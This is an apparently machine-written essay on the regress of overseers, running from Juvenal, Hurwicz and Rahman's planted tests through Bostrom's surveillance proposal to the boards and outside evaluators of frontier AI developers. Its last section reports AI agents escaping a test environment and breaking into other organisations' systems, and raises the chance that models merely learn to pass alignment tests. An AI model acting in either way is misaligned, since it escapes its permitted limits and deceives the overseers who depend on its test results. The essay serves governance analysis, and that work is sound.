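# Quis custodiet ipsos custodes: who oversees the overseers of advanced AI

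## Where does the question come from, and must every guard have a guard?

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* is Latin for "Who will guard the guards themselves?" People ask it about overseers, the people or bodies whose task is to check and correct someone else's use of power. In artificial intelligence (AI), overseers include the boards of the companies that build the most capable systems, the outside evaluators who test those systems, the regulators who write and apply the rules, and the governments above them. Some overseers have little power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that independent evaluators can look at an AI company's work and warn about it, but cannot stop it. Giving them the power to stop it would raise the question of who oversees their use of that power.

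### Juvenal and Plato

The question comes from the sixth *Satire* of Juvenal, a Roman poet of the late first and early second century. In the poem, the speaker tries to talk a man named Postumus out of marrying. Friends advise a husband to bolt the door and keep his wife in. At lines 347–348 the speaker replies by asking who will guard the guards, since a clever wife plans ahead and starts her affairs with them.

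Juvenal may not have written these words, or not in that place, and modern editors treat the passage as a later insertion. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found a medieval manuscript with 34 lines that other copies of the poem lack, including a longer version of the same passage. Scholars have argued about the lines ever since. The poet and classicist A. E. Housman defended them, and Ramsay (1918), in the preface to his edition of the satires, recorded that the editor F. Leo had also come to accept them as genuine. The dispute matters a little here because the longer version explains how the guards fail. They know about the girl's affairs, she gives them her favours in return for their silence, and everyone hushes up a crime that they now share. The guards fail because they have made a deal with the person they are guarding, not because they are lazy or stupid, and deals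 of that kind also cause most of the harm in the modern theory.

Writers have long quoted the line outside its original marital setting. John Stuart Mill quoted it in *Considerations on Representative Government* in 1861. In 2013 Alfred-Maurice de Zayas, then a United Nations independent expert, wrote in a report to the UN Human Rights Council that Juvenal's question remains a central concern of democracy.

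The line does not appear in Plato's *Republic*, which is some five centuries older, though writers sometimes credit it to that work. The closest passage suggests the opposite. Socrates is planning an ideal city with a class of guardians to defend and rule it, and at 403e he says that they must not drink, since a guardian is the last person who should lose track of where he is. His companion Glaucon agrees that it would be "absurd that a guardian should need a guard". In context, the remark is an aside about drunkenness, and the absurdity lies mostly in the meaning of the word "guardian", though later readers have given the remark a lot of weight.

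Plato returns to the problem at the end of Book III, where Socrates worries that the city's soldiers, who are stronger than its citizens, might turn on them as badly reared sheepdogs turn on the sheep like wolves. He proposes several safeguards. The founders must watch candidates from childhood, set them tasks in which they might forget their duty to the city or be talked out of it, expose them to pain, fear and pleasure, and reject those who give way. The chief safeguard is education, though Socrates declines to vouch for theirs when Glaucon says it is surely a good one. Socrates also proposes a founding myth, the "noble lie", in which all citizens are children of the same earth and the god has mixed gold into those fit to rule, and he hopes that even the rulers will believe it.

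The last safeguard is that guardians may own nothing beyond necessities. They live in houses that anyone may enter and eat at a common table. The citizens pay them a wage that leaves nothing over at the end of the year. They may not even touch gold or silver. Socrates says that once they acquire land and money of their own, they will become the citizens' enemies and masters instead of their helpers.

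Nearly all of these measures shape the guardian's character or remove his temptations. Only the open house resembles a second guard, since a passing citizen might spot a hoard of gold. It is unclear what the citizen could then do against a class that holds the weapons, and Plato offers nobody who could enforce the ban against the rulers themselves. Aristotle objected that such a city would split into two hostile camps.

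### Hurwicz's argument

Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted Juvenal's pessimism with Glaucon's optimism in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. He argues that the regress is possible but not inevitable.

Hurwicz begins by treating rules as a game. A set of rules specifies which moves each player may make and what outcome follows from each combination of moves. He calls that pair a game form, or mechanism. In an election, the moves are votes and the outcome is a winner. The rules don't include how people feel about the winner. Adding those feelings, expressed as numbers, turns the game form into a game. This separation is useful because a legislature can change the moves and outcomes but cannot directly change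 what people want.

The rulebook contains only the legal moves, but people can also make illegal ones, such as stuffing the ballot box. Hurwicz therefore defines a larger "true game" that contains every feasible move, legal or illegal, and the consequences that actually follow. Society wants its members to play the legal game, although they can make any move in the true game.

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only his or her own strategy. Such equilibria are sometimes called self-enforcing, but Hurwicz replies that this is true only if players never consider moves outside the rules. Suppose a driver can pay to use a car park, or park a mile away for free and walk. At the going price she prefers to pay, and no other legal move would suit her better. But if the car park has an unguarded back exit, she can do better by leaving through it without paying,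 an option that was left out when the equilibrium was worked out.

The shortcut also assumes that someone has built the institutions that turn moves into outcomes. Hurwicz gives the example of Social Security, the American pension system, where an agency has to collect the funds and verify who is entitled to what before the legislation has any effect.

Rules therefore need enforcement. In his terms, enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He does not require this to hold regardless of what everyone else does, because a normally honest person may see no advantage in staying honest among cheats.

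A guard's job is to make cheating unattractive, but the guard is also a player with illegal moves of his own, such as sleeping on duty or taking a bribe. Making those moves unattractive requires a second guard, who needs a third, and so on. This endless chain is the regress of guards. "An infinity of guardians is not usually available", as Hurwicz puts it, so enforcement looks impossible. Letting each guard watch several people reduces the number of guards needed, but the capacity for watching eventually runs out.

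### Ways to stop the regress

Yet many rules work tolerably well. Hurwicz calls this observation "casual empiricism" and offers several explanations of why they work, which rest on quite different assumptions.

One of Hurwicz's answers is that some devices need no guard. Nobody can bribe a row of spikes that slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit, or the sea around an island where, he mentions, tribes in what is now Washington state used to leave offenders without a boat. Hurwicz ranks physical devices as perhaps the least important of his answers, which makes sense because people still control how they are used. Someone installed the spikes and can unbolt them, just as someone decides who goes to the island.

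Hurwicz puts more weight on people he calls intervenors. An intervenor supports the rules and would not break them for gain, but must also have enough power, money, charisma or standing to discourage bad behaviour among the guards below. Hurwicz thinks that certain judges qualify, and that intervenors are perhaps "rare, but not non-existent". On his reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were intervenors. The chain of guards can end with an intervenor, but intervenors are hard to identify because anyone who wants the post has a reason to look like one. Plato's candidates are tested from childhood for much the same reason, and even those tests need an honest examiner.

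Voters can end the chain of overseers without anyone having to be unusually virtuous. Suppose that the inspectors who should protect the public and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors hold elected office. Citizens harmed by bad inspections have a motive to vote the supervisors out, so supervisors who want to keep their posts will make the inspectors do their work. Hurwicz's argument assumes free voting and what he calls "an aroused public", and the public can't be aroused by failures that an agency keeps secret.

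Ambition can have the same effect on unelected officials. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation, which led to arrests and prosecutions. Hurwicz doesn't need to assume these officials were virtuous, since the sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame. This check works as long as officials gain more from exposing bribes than from sharing in them. If the higher officials had been receiving a percentage too, self-interest might have led them to keep the bribery hidden, and Hurwicz grants that self-interest will not always produce honest conduct.

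Hurwicz's neatest answer is a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Logically, then, every guard can have a guard, and three people are enough. But Hurwicz adds the condition that watching succeeds in making people honest, which Juvenal's speaker doubted. If guard 1 pockets a coin and guard 2 sees it, guard 2 can report the theft or ask for a share. Guard 3 ought to expose guard 2 for taking a share, but guard 1, the thief, is watching guard 3. If the three split the coin, the treasure shrinks even though every guard is watched.

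Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, makes the general objection that monitors in a circle indirectly control their own monitors. He then asks whether a straight chain, with a new monitor at every link, would do better. In his model, the first monitor may accuse a suspect, the second may investigate whether that accusation was honest, the third may investigate the second, and so on. Investigating costs money and sometimes fails to find the truth. None of the monitors has any ethical motive, and one who catches the previous monitor lying can offer to hide the discovery in exchange for a bribe.

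A culprit would pay a monitor up to the amount of his fine to keep quiet, so the monitor's reward for reporting him must be at least that large. But a large reward tempts the monitor to accuse without looking. Since the next monitor will not always catch him doing this, the fine for it must be larger than the reward to deter him. He would then pay the next monitor up to that larger fine to keep quiet, so the next monitor needs a larger reward still.

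To illustrate the growth with invented numbers, suppose the first reward is 10 and a monitor who accuses blindly is himself accused 80 per cent of the time. His fine must then be at least 12.5, and so must the next monitor's reward. If the 80 per cent holds all along the chain, the reward is at least 93 after ten links and at least 867 after twenty. Rewards that keep growing at this rate eventually exceed what any society can pay. Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations can fail, truthful investigation is impossible at every link in any equilibrium free of collusion. He writes that the answer to the old question under those conditions is "no one."

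That theorem is about people without scruples who can always make a deal with their neighbour in the chain. It does not obviously apply to an electorate, which is hard to bribe in secret. Strulovici takes the theorem as a reason to think that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. That makes the intervenors discussed earlier look less optional.

### Testing the guard

Another approach is to give the first guard an incentive to look, instead of adding more guards. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, develops this approach for cases where monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what he saw. The working-paper version, Rahman (2010), opens with the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether the cash matches the bills. She has no time to check it herself. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch,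 he will report one every night without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same problem. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count either.

Ann's solution is to occasionally take money from her own till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob counts the money because he can't otherwise tell which report will get him paid.

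Rahman lists many organisations that do something similar, even though it sounds contrived. The US airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on its baggage inspectors' screens. Government auditors have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to see whether the patrols would notice. Police internal investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they would return them with all the money inside.

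This simplified example uses invented numbers, and its payments differ slightly from Ann's. In each round, a guard can check for violations at a cost of c = 1. With probability p = 0.1, his employer has secretly planted one. The guard earns B = 12 for finding it and loses F = 2 for a false accusation. Real violations are rare enough to leave out of the calculation.

| What the guard does | Violation planted (1 round in 10) | Nothing planted (9 rounds in 10) | Average per round |
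|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 12 − 1 = 11 | −1 | pB − c = 0.2 |
| Always reports "no violation" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always accuses | 12 | −2 | pB − (1 − p)F = −0.6 |

Checking is the best of the three, and a guard who checks will also catch real violations. The margin is thin, though, and the fewer violations the employer plants, the larger the reward must be. If the employer plants half as many, checking yields 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the guard is better off sleeping unless the reward rises above 20. The same trade-off appears in Rahman's own model, where an owner occasionally tells a worker to shirk in secret and pays the monitor for noticing. If the owner does this one time in a hundred, the payment has to be a hundred times the cost of monitoring.

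Rahman deals with the regress by considering a monitor who cheats in a way that no test can detect. Such cheating produces the same pattern of reports as honest monitoring, whatever the workers do, so it must expose their misconduct just as well. Suppose Bob discovers a lazier way to count the till that always gives the right answer. Ann has no reason to mind. Bob might then cut a corner in the lazier method, and another after that, but he has a finite number of things he can do, so the series has to end in a method that still works as monitoring. The monitor therefore needs guarding only against cheating that a test could reveal, and planted tests are enough for that.

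The scheme has two weaknesses, and Rahman acknowledges the first, which is collusion. If the worker tells the monitor the owner's secret instructions, both can stop making an effort. In the simplified example, a guard who knows in advance which rounds contain a planted violation earns 1.2 a round without checking anything, compared with 0.2 for honest work, so he would pay up to 1 a round for the tip. The longer version of Juvenal's passage describes the same bargain, with favours instead of money.

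The other weak point is the employer, who plants the tests and pays the rewards but is not tested himself. Rahman assumes for most of the paper that the employer keeps to the contract. An employer who secretly stopped planting violations would avoid paying the rewards, and the guard would be slow to notice. With p = 0.1, twenty rounds in a row with nothing planted would happen by chance about one time in eight. Strulovici adds that the employer and the person being watched could make a corrupt deal of their own.

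Rahman describes a variant with two workers in which all payments pass between the monitor and the workers and always add up to zero. The employer then spends nothing and gains nothing by lying, so "nobody needs to monitor the principal" (the economist's word for the employer). This works if the employer cares only about money. But a supervisor who would be embarrassed by what an alert guard might find has another reason to stop planting tests, which the payments don't remove.

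## Who would watch the watchers in Bostrom's system of global surveillance?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a state that films everyone on Earth so that nobody can prepare an act of mass destruction unseen. Such a state could do far more harm than an employer who monitors staff. Most of the paper is about why the world might need this system. Bostrom says much less about who would oversee the people running it, but some of his suggestions are specific enough to examine.

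### The argument for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than by care.

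Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries but would never have found them all. Most people would never use such a bomb, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would, whatever the punishment. With roughly eight billion people alive today, one in a million is 8,000 people.

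The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

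- States cannot police well enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone can do much about the variety of people's motives. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from something like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful of them might be enough. Halting invention would be unrealistic, and a catastrophe in itself. That leaves policing and governance, and he argues that general protection needs both. Intensive policing could catch someone building a bomb at home. It would not help if technology let whichever superpower struck first win a nuclear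 war, because the danger would come from governments, which only a higher authority could restrain. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to monitor its citizens, and some authority would have to compel the states that refused.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall, and says little about their drawbacks because he thinks these are well known.

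### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design, in which inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation.

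Bostrom writes that if the cost falls to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on the measure of GDP, which he doesn't specify. At that price, monitoring the world's 2019 population of about 7.7 billion would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim therefore narrowly fails at market rates, which are arguably the better guide because countries buy cameras and computers on world markets. Either way, the price alone would not stop a determined group of governments.

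In the vignette's only sentence about guarding the freedom officers, AI mechanisms and human overseers closely monitor everything the officers do, to prevent abuse. Bostrom does not say who employs these overseers or who would monitor them, so the same question arises about the overseers. The agency could test its officers with staged incidents, much as airports test baggage inspectors with images of bombs, but someone at the top would still decide whether to stage them.

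### A panel of a hundred citizens

In a note to that sentence, Bostrom sketches a way to take part of the job from the officers. When the AI flags a feed, the system anonymizes it and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who must watch it and vote on whether it warrants further investigation. If at least 10 vote yes, the authorities receive the feed with the person's identity restored. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and does not calculate how often the panel would be wrong. The table shows these error rates, assuming that viewers decide independently.

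| Chance that each viewer votes yes | Share of feeds sent to the authorities |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |
| 20% | 99.8% |

The panel would be good at passing on real threats. Even if only one viewer in five recognised a plot, the authorities would almost certainly receive the feed. To prevent this, a plotter would have to win over at least 91 of 100 strangers.

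Innocent people are less safe. If each viewer wrongly votes yes 5 per cent of the time, about 3 per cent of innocent people's feeds go to the authorities, but at 10 per cent about 55 per cent do. Viewers could easily become twice as suspicious in the weeks after an attack. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the AI flags one innocent person in a thousand each day. With eight billion people, that means eight million feeds and 800 million viewings a day, so the average person would serve on a panel every ten days. The authorities would receive the identified feeds of about 225,000 innocent people a day at the lower error rate and about 4.4 million at the higher one.

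The assumption that viewers err independently is also optimistic, since all 100 watch the same video and will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that nine in ten innocent feeds each mislead 3 per cent of viewers, while the tenth, perhaps of a gardener mixing fertiliser in a shed, misleads 23 per cent. The average error is still 5 per cent, but about 10 per cent of innocent feeds now go forward, nearly all of them showing harmless activities that look bad. Prejudice would have the same effect. Blurring a face does not hide a headscarf or an accent, and if 15 per cent of the population would report anyone from a disliked group, the authorities would receive 94 per cent of that group's flagged feeds.

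The panel restricts the officers' access to feeds. An officer with no other access could not follow a journalist or a former girlfriend out of curiosity, because he would receive nothing until ten strangers had agreed. But the panel does not restrain the people who write the classifier. They decide what counts as suspicious, and they could set it never to flag certain officials, in which case no citizen would see those feeds. The panel also does not restrain the people who write the law. If the law bans a protest, honest viewers may correctly vote that the protest warrants investigation.

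The panel would also need a secret ballot, which is hard to arrange when every voter wears a camera. Bostrom points out that authorities in the Panopticon would not have to break encryption, since they could see what people type and what is on their screens. If everyone follows the access rules, nobody sees how a citizen votes, but anyone who got around them once could watch the panel vote and learn which members to punish for their votes.

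### Turnkey totalitarianism and structured transparency

Bostrom argues that the Panopticon might have to exist before anyone needs it, because it would take many years to build. A blogger could post a simple recipe for mass destruction based on last week's laboratory paper, leaving only days or hours to respond. Governments could therefore build the capacity early and leave most of it unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez about compulsory home cameras that work only under a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to dismantle and useful to anyone who later wanted to misuse them.

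Bostrom's proposed safeguard is structured transparency. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information she legitimately needed. He thinks there might be no fundamental barrier to building a surveillance system that works well and is also "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he says the likelihood of achieving this in practice is a separate question.

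The keyholders' independence matters a great deal. Suppose that five keyholders must all consent and that each has a one-in-five chance of giving in to improper pressure. If they decide independently, all five give in about once in 3,000 attempts. If one government appoints all five and can dismiss them, the chance may be closer to one in five. Requiring unanimity can also cause delay. If each keyholder is out of reach 5 per cent of the time, at least one is missing 23 per cent of the time, and the system may have only minutes to stop an attack.

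Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) developed the idea more fully in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They call Juvenal's question the "recursive oversight problem". An overseer who inspects sensitive information becomes another, unusually well-informed party who could misuse it. They propose letting overseers check information without seeing it. A bomb-sniffing dog does something similar when it clears a bag without revealing its contents. With modern cryptography, an auditor could test encrypted records for signs of fraud, learn only the results, and confirm that the tests ran correctly.

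Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which would apply to the freedom tag roughly as follows. Input privacy would let the classifier process video that nobody can watch. Output privacy would stop an officer who receives an alert from working out anything more about the wearer. Input verification would show that the footage came from a real tag and that nobody had faked it. Output verification would let an outsider confirm that only the approved classifier had analysed the footage. Flow governance concerns who may change these arrangements.

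If all this worked, overseers could be added without letting more people see into everyone's private life. That is an advance on the ordinary regress, but whoever controls flow governance can undo the other four protections. Trask and colleagues concede that their tools are "morally agnostic" and that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" For example, someone could analyse perfectly encrypted data and still use the results to manipulate people.

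Later work has concentrated on the tools. *Syft 0.5* (2021) presents a software platform for structured transparency, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same five parts to AI governance. The 2023 paper also notes that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stays encrypted, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data, needs less computation but many more messages. Processing continuous video from eight billion people is a complex task, so protecting the data with these methods would make $140 a year harder to reach.

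In another note, Bostrom lists ways the safeguards could fail. Someone might subvert a well-intentioned project while carrying it out. Bugs or flaws in the institutions might come to light only after a period of normal operation. And a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build surveillance systems without its democratic safeguards. Cryptography would not prevent this, because imitators could leave it out.

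Bostrom also worries that a world government, the level above the national police, would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured it, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Hurwicz's ways of ending the regress mostly rely on people outside the corrupt deal, such as voters or ambitious rivals, and a captured world government could shut them out everywhere at once. Yet the case for overseeing a government has to rest on considerations other than the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom says that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis.

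### Objections and replies

Some critics reject Bostrom's premises. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that inventions are not random draws from an urn, since engineers build each technology out of earlier ones. He argues that researchers could map which technologies lead to which, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection, allowing that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour and that strings might tie some of them together. Ćirković grants that his map could count as a form of the risk assessment Bostrom already recommends. They disagree mainly about how far ahead anyone can predict new technologies.

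Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but doubts that anyone can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with magnesium oxide. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire, since carbon dioxide smothers it. But burning magnesium can draw oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once they understood the chemistry, they might set the whole surface alight with one intense spark. The example shows how a civilization could feel safe only because it had not yet learned enough, though it does not show that humanity faces anything similar, and Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

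Other critics accept the danger but prefer milder measures. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a 2025 reply to a well-known forecast about AI, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defenders should "armor the sheep" more and hunt down the wolves less. He says that universal surveillance by a dominant power is unworkable in a world without one. Bostrom supports several modest steps, including background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies, but he argues that they give only partial protection and that for some technologies a defence may never catch up. That is true almost by definition of the technologies he has in mind, because a weapon that cheap vaccines or shelters could defeat would not devastate civilization by default. The disagreement therefore depends on whether such weapons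 could be discovered, a question Bostrom leaves open.

Bostrom's defenders often reply, with some justification, that critics attack a recommendation he never made. He claims only that the hypothesis provides a reason in favour of surveillance, which other reasons might outweigh. But the misreading is understandable, because Bostrom states flatly in the paper's summary that a general defence against easily made weapons of mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He adds in the conclusion that people with influence over policing or global governance should consider that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection.

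The objection most relevant to Juvenal's question is that a state with this much power might be more dangerous than the weapons it was looking for. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that remedies for threats to humanity's survival do more harm than good, and calls for more democratic judgement about those remedies. Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people the police are trying to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence that oppression has this effect.

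Bostrom replies that the world may end up with such a system even if we refuse to build one. A careful project begun in a time of calm might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. If easily made nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, he suggests, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He adds that protection against such weapons might be worth even some net increase in the risk of totalitarianism.

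This argument works only if the safeguards survive the crisis. A frightened government that inherited a finished Panopticon would only need to remove the keyholders and the citizen panels. Without one, it would have to build the system first, which Bostrom estimates would take years. In the meantime it might resort to cruder measures such as mass detention, and a world with easy nukes might not have those years. Building early therefore looks better the more likely such weapons are and the harder the safeguards are to remove.

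Nielsen is more hopeful that people could design better safeguards. He calls Bostrom's proposal extreme and doubts that it would be worthwhile, but he asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while suppressing catastrophic threats. He notes that most existing surveillance regimes have little external oversight, rarely share the work among people with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He finds this encouraging because designers have hardly begun to try the obvious remedies, though he does not offer a design of his own.

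## Who checks the companies that build the most powerful AI?

Nobody has built Bostrom's Panopticon, but the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, already exist. Boards, outside evaluators, the companies' own staff and a few state governments try to keep them in check. None of these does well on all five questions that help in judging an overseer: who appoints it, who pays it, what it may see, what it can stop, and who checks it in turn.

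### Boards and trusts

A board of directors, unlike an outside evaluator, can dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors answered to a charitable mission instead of to investors. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned. Many of them had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had left the board.

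In Hurwicz's terms, the directors had the winning move in the legal game but lost the true game. They could dismiss one person, but they could not run the company if everyone else carried out a lawful threat to resign.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Under the company's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. Its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. These formal powers are far greater than any evaluator's. But the Foundation's wealth was mostly its stake of about 26 per cent in the business, so halting a release could cost it a lot of money. The two boards also had nearly the same members when the new structure began.

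Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to keep financial interests out of the decision. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees hold no Anthropic shares, choose their own successors, and elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's experience suggests that the outcome of a dispute would also depend heavily on whether employees and investors sided with the trustees.

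### Outside evaluators

Third-party evaluators test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Much of the public evidence about this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, especially from its dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would start operating without permission. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. METR then published an updated review alongside the original. The update covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make and included an appendix on how the two versions differed.

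In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined another of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence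 suggested.

Jurkovic and his co-reviewers had little protection if Anthropic disliked their findings. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

By then Anthropic had agreed to better terms for future reviews. In mid-2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent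 evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic gave up its veto. It kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

That right soon proved important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.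 In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Under the old terms, Anthropic blocked nothing, although it could have blocked everything. Under the new terms, it could not block METR's verdict, but it withheld most of the best evidence for it. The difference may be partly due to the subject, since rivals would learn more from an account of how Anthropic speeds up its research than from a critique of its monitoring. Either way, readers can't check most of that evidence themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgment when deciding whether to trust Anthropic.

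An evaluator with no power to stop a company may still affect what the company learns about itself. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic's staff noticed only while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

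Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

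*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a more specific complaint, that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

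METR's answer about money is good, and few commercial auditors could give it. It does not address friendship, which can soften a judgement without any payment, or access, which still depends on Anthropic's consent. But an evaluator with no ties to the field might not know what to look for.

A financial auditor checks a company's figures against settled rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science does not yet support "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Many companies report how their models do on alignment tests, for example, but even an independent auditor would find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

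### Employees

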